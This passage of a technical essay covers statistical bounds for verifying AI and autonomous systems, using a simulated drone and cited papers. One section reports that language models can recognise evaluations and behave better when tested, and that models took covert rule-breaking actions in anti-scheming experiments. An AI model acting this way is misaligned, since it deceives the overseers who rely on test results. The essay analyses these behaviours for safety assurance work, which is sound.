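False alarms don't invalidate this limit, because they can only raise the number of reported failures. But the calculation treats the grader's 30% miss rate as known. If that figure comes from 100 harmful outputs of which the grader missed 30, the true miss rate could be about 40%. Splitting δ equally between the two estimates raises the limit to about 1.2%. The tester must also have found those 100 outputs elsewhere, since a run with no reported failures doesn't provide any, and the grader may miss more of the kind of harm the new model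 produces.

### Letting a model or a grader abstain

Another way to limit errors is to accept an output only when the model seems sure of it. In *COIN*, the outputs are answers to questions, and the tester calibrates the cut-off as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers. Record the model's answer to each and a score for its uncertainty.
2. For a given threshold, count the answers with a lower uncertainty and the number of these that are wrong.
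3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson limit from those two numbers.
4. Use the highest threshold at which the limit is still acceptable. In use, withhold every answer that is less certain.

If a threshold accepts 400 answers and ten are wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted answers is about 4.2%. The guarantee applies to accepted answers as a group, and only when new questions come from the same distribution as those tested.

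Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the idea to a language model that grades other models' answers. If the grader's uncertainty is too high, it searches the web and tries again under a second threshold. If its uncertainty is still too high, a person grades the answer. On one set of questions, with a permitted error rate of 20%, web search raised the share of answers that one grader could grade without a person from 7% to 82%. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the graders could do this for at most 21% of answers in any test, and often for none.

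Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method picks the best pair after seeing the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration answers, there can be up to a million pairs. For a 5% limit, 59 accepted verdicts without an error are enough for one fixed pair, but dividing δ among a million pairs raises this to 328. Badshah and colleagues offer such a correction as a cautious variant. Their main experiments don't use it, yet the error rate averaged over 100 random splits of the data was always within the limit. This is encouraging, but an average doesn't show whether the limit held for 95% of calibration sets, as the guarantee requires.

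A grader can have a low error rate among accepted verdicts and still have a high miss rate. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a grader that confidently calls everything harmless is wrong only 1% of the time, so it meets a 5% error limit even though it misses every harmful output. To correct a red-team run's limit on the rate of harmful outputs, a tester needs the share of harmful outputs that the grader misses.

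*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) returns a set of answers, instead of one, to questions with many possible answers. It first finds how many answers the model must generate for at least one to be correct often enough, and abstains if the largest permitted number is too few. It then uses conformal risk control to remove doubtful answers. If the first stage may fail on 5% of questions and the second may lose the correct answers on 10% of the rest, the total allowed failure rate is 14.5%. Wang and colleagues state that this total holds with confidence 1−δ, but that confidence applies only to the first stage, because conformal risk control limits only an average over calibration sets.

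### Repeated attempts

A harm rate that is small for one attempt may not stay small for someone who keeps trying. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one harmful output in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

A run of 520 prompts with no successful attack is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.57% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt must be below about 0.005%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58,000 trials without a success. The same arithmetic applies to a company whose agent completes 1,000 runs a day.

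If the 0.1% is p(x) for one prompt, an attacker can reach the 63% chance of success by sending that prompt 1,000 times. But the 0.1% may be an average over prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 always causes a failure and the others never do, repeating a randomly chosen prompt leaves the chance of success at 0.1%. The attacker reaches 63% by drawing a new prompt each time. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better, so 63% isn't an upper limit.

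## When the samples do not represent use

After 1,000 simulated flights without a failure, the tester can report with 95% confidence that the failure probability p in the simulator is at most 0.30%. If real flights have a different failure probability, this bound is still correct for the simulator, but it no longer limits how often real flights fail. The conformal prediction guarantee can also fail, because its proof requires the new flight to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration flights, and a flight in unusually bad weather is more likely to rank among the worst. Scenario optimization loses its guarantee when the new constraint comes from a different distribution than the sampled ones. In each case, more samples from the simulator make the results for the simulator more precise but don't correct for its differences from real flights.

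### Subgroups hidden in an average

Even when the samples match use exactly, a low average failure rate can hide a high one in some group of inputs. Suppose night flights make up 2% of use, half of them fail, and daytime flights never do. The overall failure rate is 1%, so a guarantee of 99% coverage can hold even though half of the night flights fail. If night flights later rise to 20% of use, the overall failure rate rises to 10%, although the controller hasn't changed.

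*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's forecasts could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. Each patient wants conditional coverage, a 95% probability that the forecast is right for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

No useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution. If a condition such as wind speed varies continuously, the sample will almost certainly contain no flight at exactly 7.31 metres per second, so the data can't rule out that the controller might behave quite differently at that speed. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that a method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every such input. The theorem does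 not rule out methods that assume more about the distribution. Lindemann and colleagues mention a finite set of possible inputs as one such assumption, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution.

A weaker aim is to cover every group that makes up at least a share s of use, including groups nobody has thought of. Ordinary conformal prediction achieves this if the tester replaces α with α·s. If the promise failed on more than a share α of such a group's flights, that group alone would push the overall failure rate above α·s. To get 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of flights, the tester needs 99.98% coverage overall, which takes at least 4,999 calibration flights and usually a much smaller promised distance. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that covers every group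 of that size can do substantially better.

Naming the groups in advance takes far fewer samples. The tester calibrates separately on night flights and day flights, and each group gets its own threshold and guarantee. To cover 99% of night flights with 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 of them. Random sampling would take about 15,000 flights to collect that many, so it is better to simulate night flights directly. If the tester wants ten groups to meet the target at once, each gets a tenth of δ and needs 528 flights.

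Lindemann and colleagues also describe scores that adapt to the conditions, for example by dividing each forecast error by the error that a second model predicts. Night flights get a wider margin if the second model predicts larger errors for them. This often evens out the coverage across conditions, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

A tester can detect a bad subgroup by recording the conditions of every flight and comparing failure rates across them. In the night example, 1,000 flights would include about 20 at night. If ten of those failed, the 95% interval for the night failure rate would be 27% to 73%, which is enough to reveal a problem despite the small sample. To find groups nobody has named, the tester can train a simple model to predict failures from the recorded conditions, then check on fresh flights whether the ones it flags fail more often.

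### Allowing for a shift of limited size

If the tester can limit how far use differs from the test, a bound on p can be turned into a bound on the failure rate in use. One way to measure the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If this distance is at most τ, then

failure rate in use ≤ p + τ

With a τ of 0.02, the limit of 0.30% becomes 2.30%. No number of clean flights can bring it below 2%, because the extra two percentage points of probability might all fall on flights that fail.

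The other way is to limit the likelihood ratio. If no condition is more than B times as common in use as in the test, then

failure rate in use ≤ B·p

This limit shrinks with more testing, but supporting the same claim takes roughly B times as many flights. If night flights make up 2% of test flights and 20% of real ones, B is 10 and τ is 0.18. After 1,000 test flights without a failure, the ratio gives a limit of 3.0% and total variation gives 18.3%. Total variation gives the better limit if the only difference is that 0.1% of real flights encounter snow, which the simulator never produces. It adds only 0.1 percentage points, whereas the ratio is infinite and gives no limit.

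Robust conformal prediction applies the same idea to a threshold. It assumes that the distribution of scores in use differs from the calibration distribution by at most a stated amount, then picks a more cautious rank. If that amount is 0.02 in total variation, the tenth smallest of the drone's 1,000 distances, 2.6 metres, supports 97% coverage instead of 99%. Coverage of 99% would require an infinite threshold, which Lindemann and colleagues warn can happen when shifts are large.

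The weakness of all these limits is that someone has to supply τ or B. With logs from real flights, a tester can at least find out whether τ is too small. The tester trains a classifier to tell real flights from simulated ones and tries it on fresh flights, half real and half simulated. If its true accuracy is c, the total variation distance is at least 2c − 1. A τ of 0.02 therefore allows an accuracy of at most 51%, and reliably distinguishing 51% from guessing takes about 15,000 fresh flights. A classifier that does no better than chance doesn't prove that there is no shift, since a better one might succeed.

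### Reweighting the calibration scores

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that a team calibrates in one market and uses in another. Inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in both markets, but the mix of inputs differs. The threshold can still be wrong for the new market, because it came from scores pooled over the old mix.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this if the tester knows how the mix has changed. It extends the reweighting of a designed test set to conformal thresholds. Each calibration flight gets the weight

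w(x) = (probability of conditions x in use) / (probability of conditions x in calibration)

The new flight is weighted by the same formula, and its score is assumed to be infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which flights scoring at or below it hold at least 1−α of the total weight. The formula printed by Lindemann and colleagues inverts the ratio, an easy mistake to make, which gives extra weight to the conditions that have become rarer.

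When night flights go from 2% to 20% of use, each night flight in the calibration set gets a weight of 10 and each day flight about 0.82. If the drone's closest calibration flight was at night, the tester can then promise only the smallest distance, 1.05 metres, at 99% coverage, instead of 2.6 metres. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 flights to about 377, by a common rule of thumb that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

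The method assumes that flights under the same conditions turn out the same way in use as in the simulator. If the real drone's motors respond more slowly than the simulated ones, the weights don't correct for this. The tester can detect such a difference by flying the real drone under conditions copied from the simulator and comparing the distances.

Sometimes the distribution drifts and nobody knows the ratio. In 2023 Barber and her three co-authors published a version of conformal prediction for data that are not exchangeable. The tester fixes the weights in advance, usually giving more to recent flights, and the coverage is at least

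1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ·dᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of flight i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights, each of which is at most 1. The term dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data set and the same data set with flight i and the new flight swapped. For independent flights, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two flights. Suppose wear on the motors shifts the distribution by at most 0.00001 per flight. With 1,000 equally weighted flights and α at 1%, the loss is at most one percentage point, so coverage is at least 98%. Using only the latest 200 flights raises this to 98.8%, but a threshold from 200 flights varies more from one calibration set to the next. The dᵢ are usually unknown, so the formula is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying a drone.

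Adaptive conformal prediction drops all assumptions about the distribution and adjusts α after each flight:

new α = old α + γ(target α − e), where e is 1 if the last promise failed and 0 if it held

With a target of 1%, one failed prediction lowers α by as much as 99 correct ones raise it, and γ sets the size of the steps. Lindemann and colleagues note that the result is only a long-run average. The method can warn an operator that conditions have changed, but it detects the change from failed predictions, some of which may be crashes.

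### Guarantees for a family of distributions

Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, try to avoid having to know the shift. They bound the performance of a simulated robot for a whole family of distributions over its starting states:

(1−c)·P + c·Q

P is a mixture of uniform distributions over the regions that the method has explored, Q can be any distribution, and c is the share that comes from Q. The method works as follows:

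1. Simulate the robot from a first set of starting states and train three small networks to predict its performance. The highest and lowest of the three predictions form an interval. This ensemble is the "imprecise neural network".
2. Use a deterministic verifier to find the starting state where the three networks disagree most.
3. Simulate 200 more runs from around that state, retrain the networks, and repeat. The experiments used 20 rounds and 4,200 runs in total.
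4. Use the verifier to find the lowest prediction over the explored regions, and subtract a safety margin.

The ten case studies are standard simulated machines, from a pendulum with four input dimensions to a humanoid with 47, each run by a learned controller. When the test states came from a different distribution than the calibration states, ordinary conformal prediction covered between 91% and 100% of runs and missed the 95% target in six of the ten cases. The imprecise networks covered at least 99% in all ten. In a separate test with 20,000 runs per machine, more than 99% of runs performed better than the calculated lower limit.

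These results are less decisive than they look. Ordinary conformal prediction also fell below 95% in four cases without any shift, so the shift had only a modest effect. Robust conformal prediction with an allowance of 0.02 for the shift met the target in all ten cases, and its intervals were narrower than those of the imprecise networks in seven. For the pendulum, the imprecise networks' interval was 35 times as wide. The advantage of the imprecise networks is that Dutta and colleagues didn't have to choose an allowance.

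The proof assumes that training has fully minimised the networks' loss, and it gives no confidence level for the finite sample. The family also can't be very broad. If even one starting state always leads to poor performance, Q could put all its weight there, so a 95% guarantee is impossible once c exceeds 5%. A tester can partly check the assumption about training by comparing the predicted intervals with fresh runs, as Dutta and colleagues did, but their runs came from only two members of the family.

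### Perception errors that depend on where the system is

A camera may estimate a car's position well on a straight road and badly at a corner. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and calibrates a separate error bound for each. A run's score for a region is its largest estimation error while the car is in that region. The regions split a total allowed failure rate α of 5%, so by a union bound, all the error bounds hold together on at least 95% of runs. A deterministic program then uses these bounds and the known laws of motion to calculate every position the car could reach.

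Using a whole run as one sample greatly reduces the data needed. A union bound over the 90 time steps of a run would leave each step an α of 0.056%, which requires at least 1,799 calibration runs. Geng and colleagues had 1,500 in their first experiment, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill while estimating its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the calculated position ranges had a total size of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best method that varies its error bound over time, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the ranges were larger than those of the time-based method.

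The second experiment used a small racing car that steers using laser measurements. The method showed that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.99 for the time-based method, and the two methods' position ranges had almost the same total area. Measured coverage was about 97.5%, above the 95% target, probably because the union bound is conservative.

Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a distribution shift. They are a shift for the perception network, which was trained on sharp images, but not between the calibration and test runs, which both used blurred images. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can measure a network's errors outside its training data, but not that bounds calibrated on sharp images would hold if images were blurred in use. Also, under the stated guarantee for a region, every run that never enters the region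 counts as a success. If α is 1% and 2% of runs enter a region, the bound could fail in half of those runs without violating the guarantee. A tester can detect this by measuring coverage separately among the runs that enter each region.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

An AI agent's steps are even less independent than the positions of a car. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step of an agent built on a language model depends on the text before it, so the steps are not the independent samples that PAC bounds require.

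Suppose an agent completes 50 episodes of 20 steps each and never takes an unauthorised action. Treating the steps as 1,000 independent trials gives a limit of 0.30% on the share of bad steps. But an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may act wrongly at every later step, so the steps can't be assumed independent. The 50 clean episodes limit the share of bad episodes to 5.8%, and since every step of a bad episode could be bad, the limit on the share of bad steps is also 5.8%. The test gives no limit for episodes of 200 steps, where the agent works from a much longer history.

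Getting different plans from the same instruction does not by itself violate the usual assumptions, though Bensalem and colleagues argue that it does. If each episode starts afresh with the same model and settings, the plans are independent draws from one distribution, and the tester can count episodes as usual. The assumptions fail if the agent carries memories from one episode to the next, or if someone updates the model during the test. Bensalem and colleagues list partial remedies for dependence within an episode, including martingale bounds, which allow each step's risk to depend on earlier steps. They add that nobody has yet extended these to the variable-length, multi-layer records they want to certify.

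Safety checks can depend on each other too. If three filters each miss 1% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, all three miss one harmful action in a million. If all three rely on the same language model, they might miss the same actions, and the joint rate could be as high as 1%. Bensalem and colleagues warn that even filters built on different models may fail together, because leading models share much of their training data.

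The tester can check for dependence by comparing the results with the same results in shuffled order. If failures occur next to each other more often than in nearly all the shuffled versions, the trials are probably not exchangeable. If no trial failed, the tester can look for a similar pattern in scores such as the drone's distances.

### Inputs that an adversary chooses

As with perturbed images, a bound on p doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds. Someone who wants the drone to crash can wait for night or place an obstacle where the controller handles it worst.

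A limit is still possible if the attacker controls only a share a of the inputs. If every one of those fails, then

failure rate in use ≤ (1−a)·p + a

If a is 1%, the drone's limit rises from 0.30% to 1.30%. Using this formula requires a reason to believe that a is small, such as a restriction on who can send requests to the system. An attacker who finds one failure can repeat it, so a may grow quickly once an attack works.

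Operators can watch for failures that share an unusual feature, or for a sudden rise in a previously rare kind of input. They may catch a repeated attack this way, but probably not a single well-chosen one. Before deployment, the tester can only attack the system directly and list the attempts.

### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may be able to detect from a prompt that it is being tested, and behave better than it does in use. This violates the sampling assumption even if the test covers the right topics in the right proportions, because the cue is part of the input and makes test prompts differ from prompts in use.

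Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts and never causes harm on those. On prompts that it takes for real use, it causes harm 2% of the time. The test then measures a harm rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in use. If the tester knew that the model recognises at most a share t of the test, and the remaining prompts resembled real use, a corrected limit would be

harm rate in use ≤ p / (1−t)

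With t at 90%, a limit of 0.30% becomes 3.0%. If the model might recognise every test prompt, there is no limit.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the result doesn't show that they behave differently when they think they are being tested.

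In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became less frequent as it increased, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests. The experiment is good evidence that awareness of being tested can bias a measured failure rate, though the size of the bias in ordinary use is unknown.

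Testers can detect such a bias by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the failure rates. They can also read the model's reasoning for mentions of testing, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Drawing prompts at random from recorded use removes many of the cues that a prompt is a test, such as tidy wording and implausible stories. It also makes the mix of topics match real use during the recorded period. An agent may still notice that the files are fake or that its emails aren't delivered. Recorded prompts also can't reveal behaviour that depends on something new, such as a tool the agent will receive next month.

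A stronger approach is to audit live use, choosing episodes at random only after they have ended, so that the model can't behave differently in the ones the auditor will check. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 episodes in a month, and an auditor checks 3,000 of them this way and finds no violations. With 95% confidence, at most about 100 of the month's episodes contained a violation that the auditor would have recognised. By then, any harm has already happened, and the limit doesn't cover the next month if the users, the tools or the model change.

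## Deciding whether the guarantee is strong enough

An upper limit on the failure probability p can settle whether to deploy only if someone has decided how large p may be. The tester should set this tolerance, ε, before the first flight, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a tolerance that the results already meet.

### From losses to a tolerance

Suppose each drone flight is worth $100 and each failure costs $50,000. If p is the probability that a flight fails, flying pays on average when $50,000 × p is less than $100, so p must be under 0.2%.

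After 1,000 flights without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.30%. At that rate, failures would cost 150 dollars per flight, more than the flight brings in. Someone who took the observed rate of zero as the true rate would expect failures to cost nothing, and would deploy. Lowering the limit to 0.2% takes a total of 1,497 flights without a failure.

The tester may add the missing 497 flights to the first 1,000, because 1,000 flights could not have supported the claim whatever their result. But if any of the 497 fails, the verdict is "not shown".

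At 10,000 flights a year, the limits translate into failures and money as follows:

| Clean flights in the test | 95% limit on p | Expected failures per year at the limit | Yearly result at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 | Loss of about 500,000 dollars |
| 1,497 | 0.20% | 20 | Break-even |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 10 | Gain of about 500,000 dollars |

These are averages. With 20 failures expected, the actual number falls between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years. A company that could not survive one failure has to set a limit on the chance of any failure in the whole year, rather than on the chance per flight. For the chance of any failure in 10,000 flights to stay below 5%, p must be under about five in a million. Showing that p is this low takes about 584,000 flights without a failure.

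Rejecting a good controller also loses money. A controller that fails on 0.05% of flights would earn 750,000 dollars a year, but it has only a 47% chance of completing 1,497 flights without a failure. A plan of about 5,250 flights that allows up to five failures supports the same 0.2% claim, and this controller would pass it 95% of the time. If simulated flights cost little, the larger plan is clearly better.

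Break-even is a poor criterion when failures injure people. British safety practice requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so a cheap improvement is still required after the system has met its limit. If a 20,000-dollar repair would cut p from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would prevent about ten failures a year. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability matters for this reason. He thinks it is possible only in some cases, so standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

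The public may also want a much lower rate than the accounts require. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that cutting Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths tenfold would not be nearly enough for driverless cars, because 320 deaths would still be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby find a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so showing a hundredfold improvement with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident.

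### Confidence and belief

The probability that a controller that passes the 1,497-flight test has a p under 0.2% depends on which controllers the engineers submit, so it is not necessarily 95%. Suppose they submit 100 good controllers, each with a p of 0.01%, and 900 bad ones, each with a p of 0.25%. About 86 good ones and 21 bad ones pass, so one in five of those that pass is bad. If 900 were good and 100 bad, only about 0.3% of those that pass would be bad, even though the test and its 95% confidence would be the same.

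A Bayesian analysis includes this missing information in its prior, which describes the assessor's beliefs about p before testing. If the prior treats every value of p as equally likely, then after 1,000 clean flights the next flight has a 1 in 1,002 chance of failing. The expected cost is then about 50 dollars, so an assessor using this analysis would approve deployment, while one using the 95% limit would reject it on the same evidence.

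The two methods give different answers because the Bayesian calculation averages over good and bad possibilities, while the limit restricts how often a tester approves a controller that loses money. The same prior leaves a 13% probability that p is above 0.2%, and a fleet with such a controller would lose money year after year. An owner who can absorb that loss might reasonably deploy. But the Bayesian result also depends on the prior. Of the two standard priors meant to express ignorance rather than any knowledge of drones, one puts the 95% limit above the break-even point and the other puts it just below.

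Bloomfield and Rushby find a clean record less reassuring. If a system runs for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failing. Under the flat prior, the drone also has about a 50% chance of repeating its clean record, but only a 9% chance of completing the next 10,000 flights without a failure.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less than a full prior. The assessor states one belief, such as 95% confidence that the system contains no faults, and the calculation puts the remaining 5% wherever it does most harm. For the drone, the most harmful place is a p of about one in 1,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough to survive the test quite often. After 1,000 clean flights, the results are:

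| Prior confidence that the controller never fails | Highest possible chance that the next flight fails |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| None | No limit |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if we start with 95% confidence in a design and the system then runs for n hours without failure, it is likely to run for another 10n hours without failure. For a drone that has completed 1,000 clean flights, the calculation gives a probability of at least 96% that the next 10,000 will also be clean. The prior already guaranteed 95% before the drone had flown, so almost all the assurance comes from the belief about the design.

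In conventional engineering, that belief comes from thoroughly examining how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for machine learning, because a network's behaviour comes from training examples and its inner workings are opaque. Anyone using the table's first row for a neural controller would therefore have to explain where the 95% came from.

Developers who have justified prior confidence in a system can also gather evidence over time, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. If a new fleet will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to start, and the first year's record then supports operation in the second. They acknowledge that early users bear more risk and that the argument fails if the environment or the software changes.

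### What a conformal guarantee contributes to a decision

A conformal guarantee is hard to turn into an expected loss. If the drone stays at least 2.6 metres from obstacles on 99% of flights, the other 1% might all stay 2.5 metres clear or might all crash. The expected loss could be anywhere from zero to 500 dollars per flight, so the guarantee doesn't establish whether it exceeds the 100-dollar benefit. A tester using conformal prediction for this decision should set the guarantee at the 1-metre rule and choose a coverage level that matches the 0.2% tolerance.

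Kladny and colleagues worry about medical decisions based on a single calibration. Doctors might use a system's stated uncertainty to choose between immediate treatment, further tests and monitoring. If 100 hospitals each calibrated on only ten images, as in the colon experiment, and then examined 1,000 more, about 19 of them should expect over 150 misses each, rather than the planned 100.

Kladny and colleagues worry that inexperienced clinicians will accept calibration sets that are too small, because the best-known theorem holds for sets of any size. They ask for reporting standards that explain what the guarantee means in practice. Such standards would help, but even a correct coverage figure counts every miss equally. Two of the nine tissue types in their data are associated with cancer, and an overall 90% guarantee allows most of the misses to fall on those two.

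Datta and colleagues object to treating conformal sets as beliefs. Someone with a probability distribution for tonight's clearance can update it on hearing that the wind has risen, then compare the expected losses of flying and waiting. The 99% guarantee is an average over the calibration conditions, so it comes with no rule for updating it. Datta and colleagues prove that extending conformal ranks into a full system of sequential probabilities leaves that system open to a Dutch book, a collection of bets that each look favourable but together ensure a loss.

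They still recommend conformal prediction as a final check, for example to stop the system from issuing forecasts that lack the required coverage, while a probabilistic model supplies the beliefs that earlier stages update and pass on. This division makes sense, although the updated beliefs are only as good as the model.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far below anything the drone's owner would ask for. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) was prompted by requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). The 1993 paper argued that such requirements often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating them is more often the obstacle than meeting them.

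Bloomfield and Rushby calculate how much testing an airliner would need. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which may mean a billion flights of about 90 minutes, so the failure rate must be roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running continuously. For 95% confidence, the test would need to be three times as long.

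Simulation can shorten the testing, but at these rates the claim depends much more on the simulator's accuracy than on the number of flights. Even if a computer could run three billion flights, a simulator that misrepresented one real flight in a million would require an allowance a thousand times the tolerance of one in a billion.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a valid test is hard to run even for a failure rate of one in 1,000. The tests must be random draws from an accurate profile of use, the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and whatever decides whether a run passes must be correct. They exaggerate when they add that a test with any failures would need an astronomical number of runs, because by the exact bound, allowing one failure raises the number by only about 60%.

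One proposal is to rely on the AI component as little as possible. Simpler systems, some conventionally engineered, monitor its behaviour and intervene when it goes wrong. For example, a drone might carry a separate distance sensor that stops it near a wall. Such guards are difficult to build where recognising danger requires machine learning, as it does for a car among pedestrians. The tester can still test the controller and guard as one system and count its failures, which avoids assuming that the two fail independently.

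### How proofs and statistical bounds compare

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of high-risk AI to provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts: a world model that describes the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10:

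| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to randomly filled templates |
| 4–5 | Automated searches for failures, first from outside the system and then using its internal states |
| 6–7 | Searches that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 8 | A statement of how much remains uncovered after a finite search |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
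| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

On this scale, a strong guarantee requires level 8 or higher. The scale doesn't include PAC or conformal bounds, and a PAC bound fits it awkwardly. The procedure resembles level 3 because the tester runs randomly generated cases, but the result resembles level 9, except that the bound may be false with probability δ. If δ is one in a billion, that exception hardly matters, and the assumptions about the distribution are a much greater concern. The order of levels 3 to 5 is also misleading for someone who needs a failure rate, because the directed searches at levels 4 and 5 give no bound on it.

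Dalrymple and colleagues accept that extensive testing can support a quantitative claim. In their example, a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. This is too generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and the 95% upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles. A more serious problem, and their main objection to testing, is that it assumes use will resemble the test. Other drivers may become more aggressive towards self-driving cars, and an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test.

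A proof has the same difficulty, because it holds only for the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most w at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1−w)^n. If w is 1 in 10,000, that lower bound is about 90% for a plan of 1,000 steps. They argue that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit, so that people can examine them.

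Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reject a single ranking of guarantees in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. They write that formal verification guarantees a result for every case in a specified set, while conformal prediction guarantees average performance under assumptions about the data. Either guarantee can be sound and still fail to cover the real danger. A proof might show that small pixel changes cannot fool a detector of faked photographs, but a propagandist can present an authentic photograph as evidence of a different event. A conformal guarantee would account for such cases if they were in the calibration data, but it could fail if they became more common. The survey recommends using both methods and stating which guarantee covers which component.

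This view seems better for most decisions. The drone's owner can use the 0.2% limit to estimate how many failures to expect next year, provided that the simulator resembles real use. A proof that no small change to a camera image alters the steering is valuable against an attacker, but it doesn't provide that estimate.

### Combining proofs with samples

If a proof covers part of the input distribution, the tester needs fewer samples. In *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, Walker and Lomuscio (2024) tighten Hoeffding's bound for cases where a verifier has shown that a network makes no errors in some region. They assume that the region contains a known share v of the probability and was chosen independently of the test sample. For 1,000 error-free samples at 95% confidence, their formula lowers the upper limit on the error rate from 3.9% to 2.8% when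 v is 90%.

The improvement is small. Even if the proof covered everything, the formula would give 2.7%. Walker and Lomuscio attribute this weakness to the inequality they use to get a simple expression. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.30% without any proof.

The tester can gain much more by sampling only where the proof does not apply. All failures lie outside the verified region, so

p = (1−v) × (failure probability outside the region)

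Suppose a verifier proves that the simulated drone keeps its distance in all winds under 8 metres per second, and that 90% of flights have such winds. The tester draws conditions as usual but runs only the flights with stronger winds. If 1,000 of these flights are run and all are clean, the failure probability in stronger winds is at most 0.30%, and p is at most 0.03%. Showing that p is at most 0.2% took 1,497 clean ordinary flights, but now takes only 149 clean flights in stronger winds. Running 1,000 ordinary flights would gain nothing from the proof, because about 900 of them would have winds the verifier had already covered.

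Walker and Lomuscio leave the question of how to estimate v in practice to later work, but they show how their bound could include a confidence interval for it. For the drone, the tester can draw 10,000 sets of conditions without simulating the flights and count how many fall in the region. If 9,000 do, and the tester splits δ between the two estimates, the limit on p rises from 0.03% to about 0.04%.

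The hard part is proving safety for a region that contains a large share of the probability. This may be possible for a small controller with a few sensor readings and a simple model of the drone's motion. For camera images, verified regions are usually tiny neighbourhoods around individual images, and the next image will almost certainly fall outside all of them.

### What a verification report must state

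A reader should be able to recompute the limit and judge whether it applies to the intended use. For the drone, a sufficient report could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | Controller version 7, frozen before the first test flight |
| Safety property | The drone stays at least 1 metre from every obstacle |
| Distribution | Wind from one year of records at the site; obstacle layouts drawn at random from a survey; no rain or snow |
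| Unit | One complete flight, with conditions drawn independently of other flights |
| Sample size, n | 1,497 flights, none excluded |
| Failures | 0 |
| Tolerance, ε | 0.2%, from a benefit of 100 dollars per flight and a loss of 50,000 per failure |
| Confidence, 1−δ | 95%, one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound |
| Fixed in advance | ε, δ, n and a pass mark of zero failures; no other version flew these flights |
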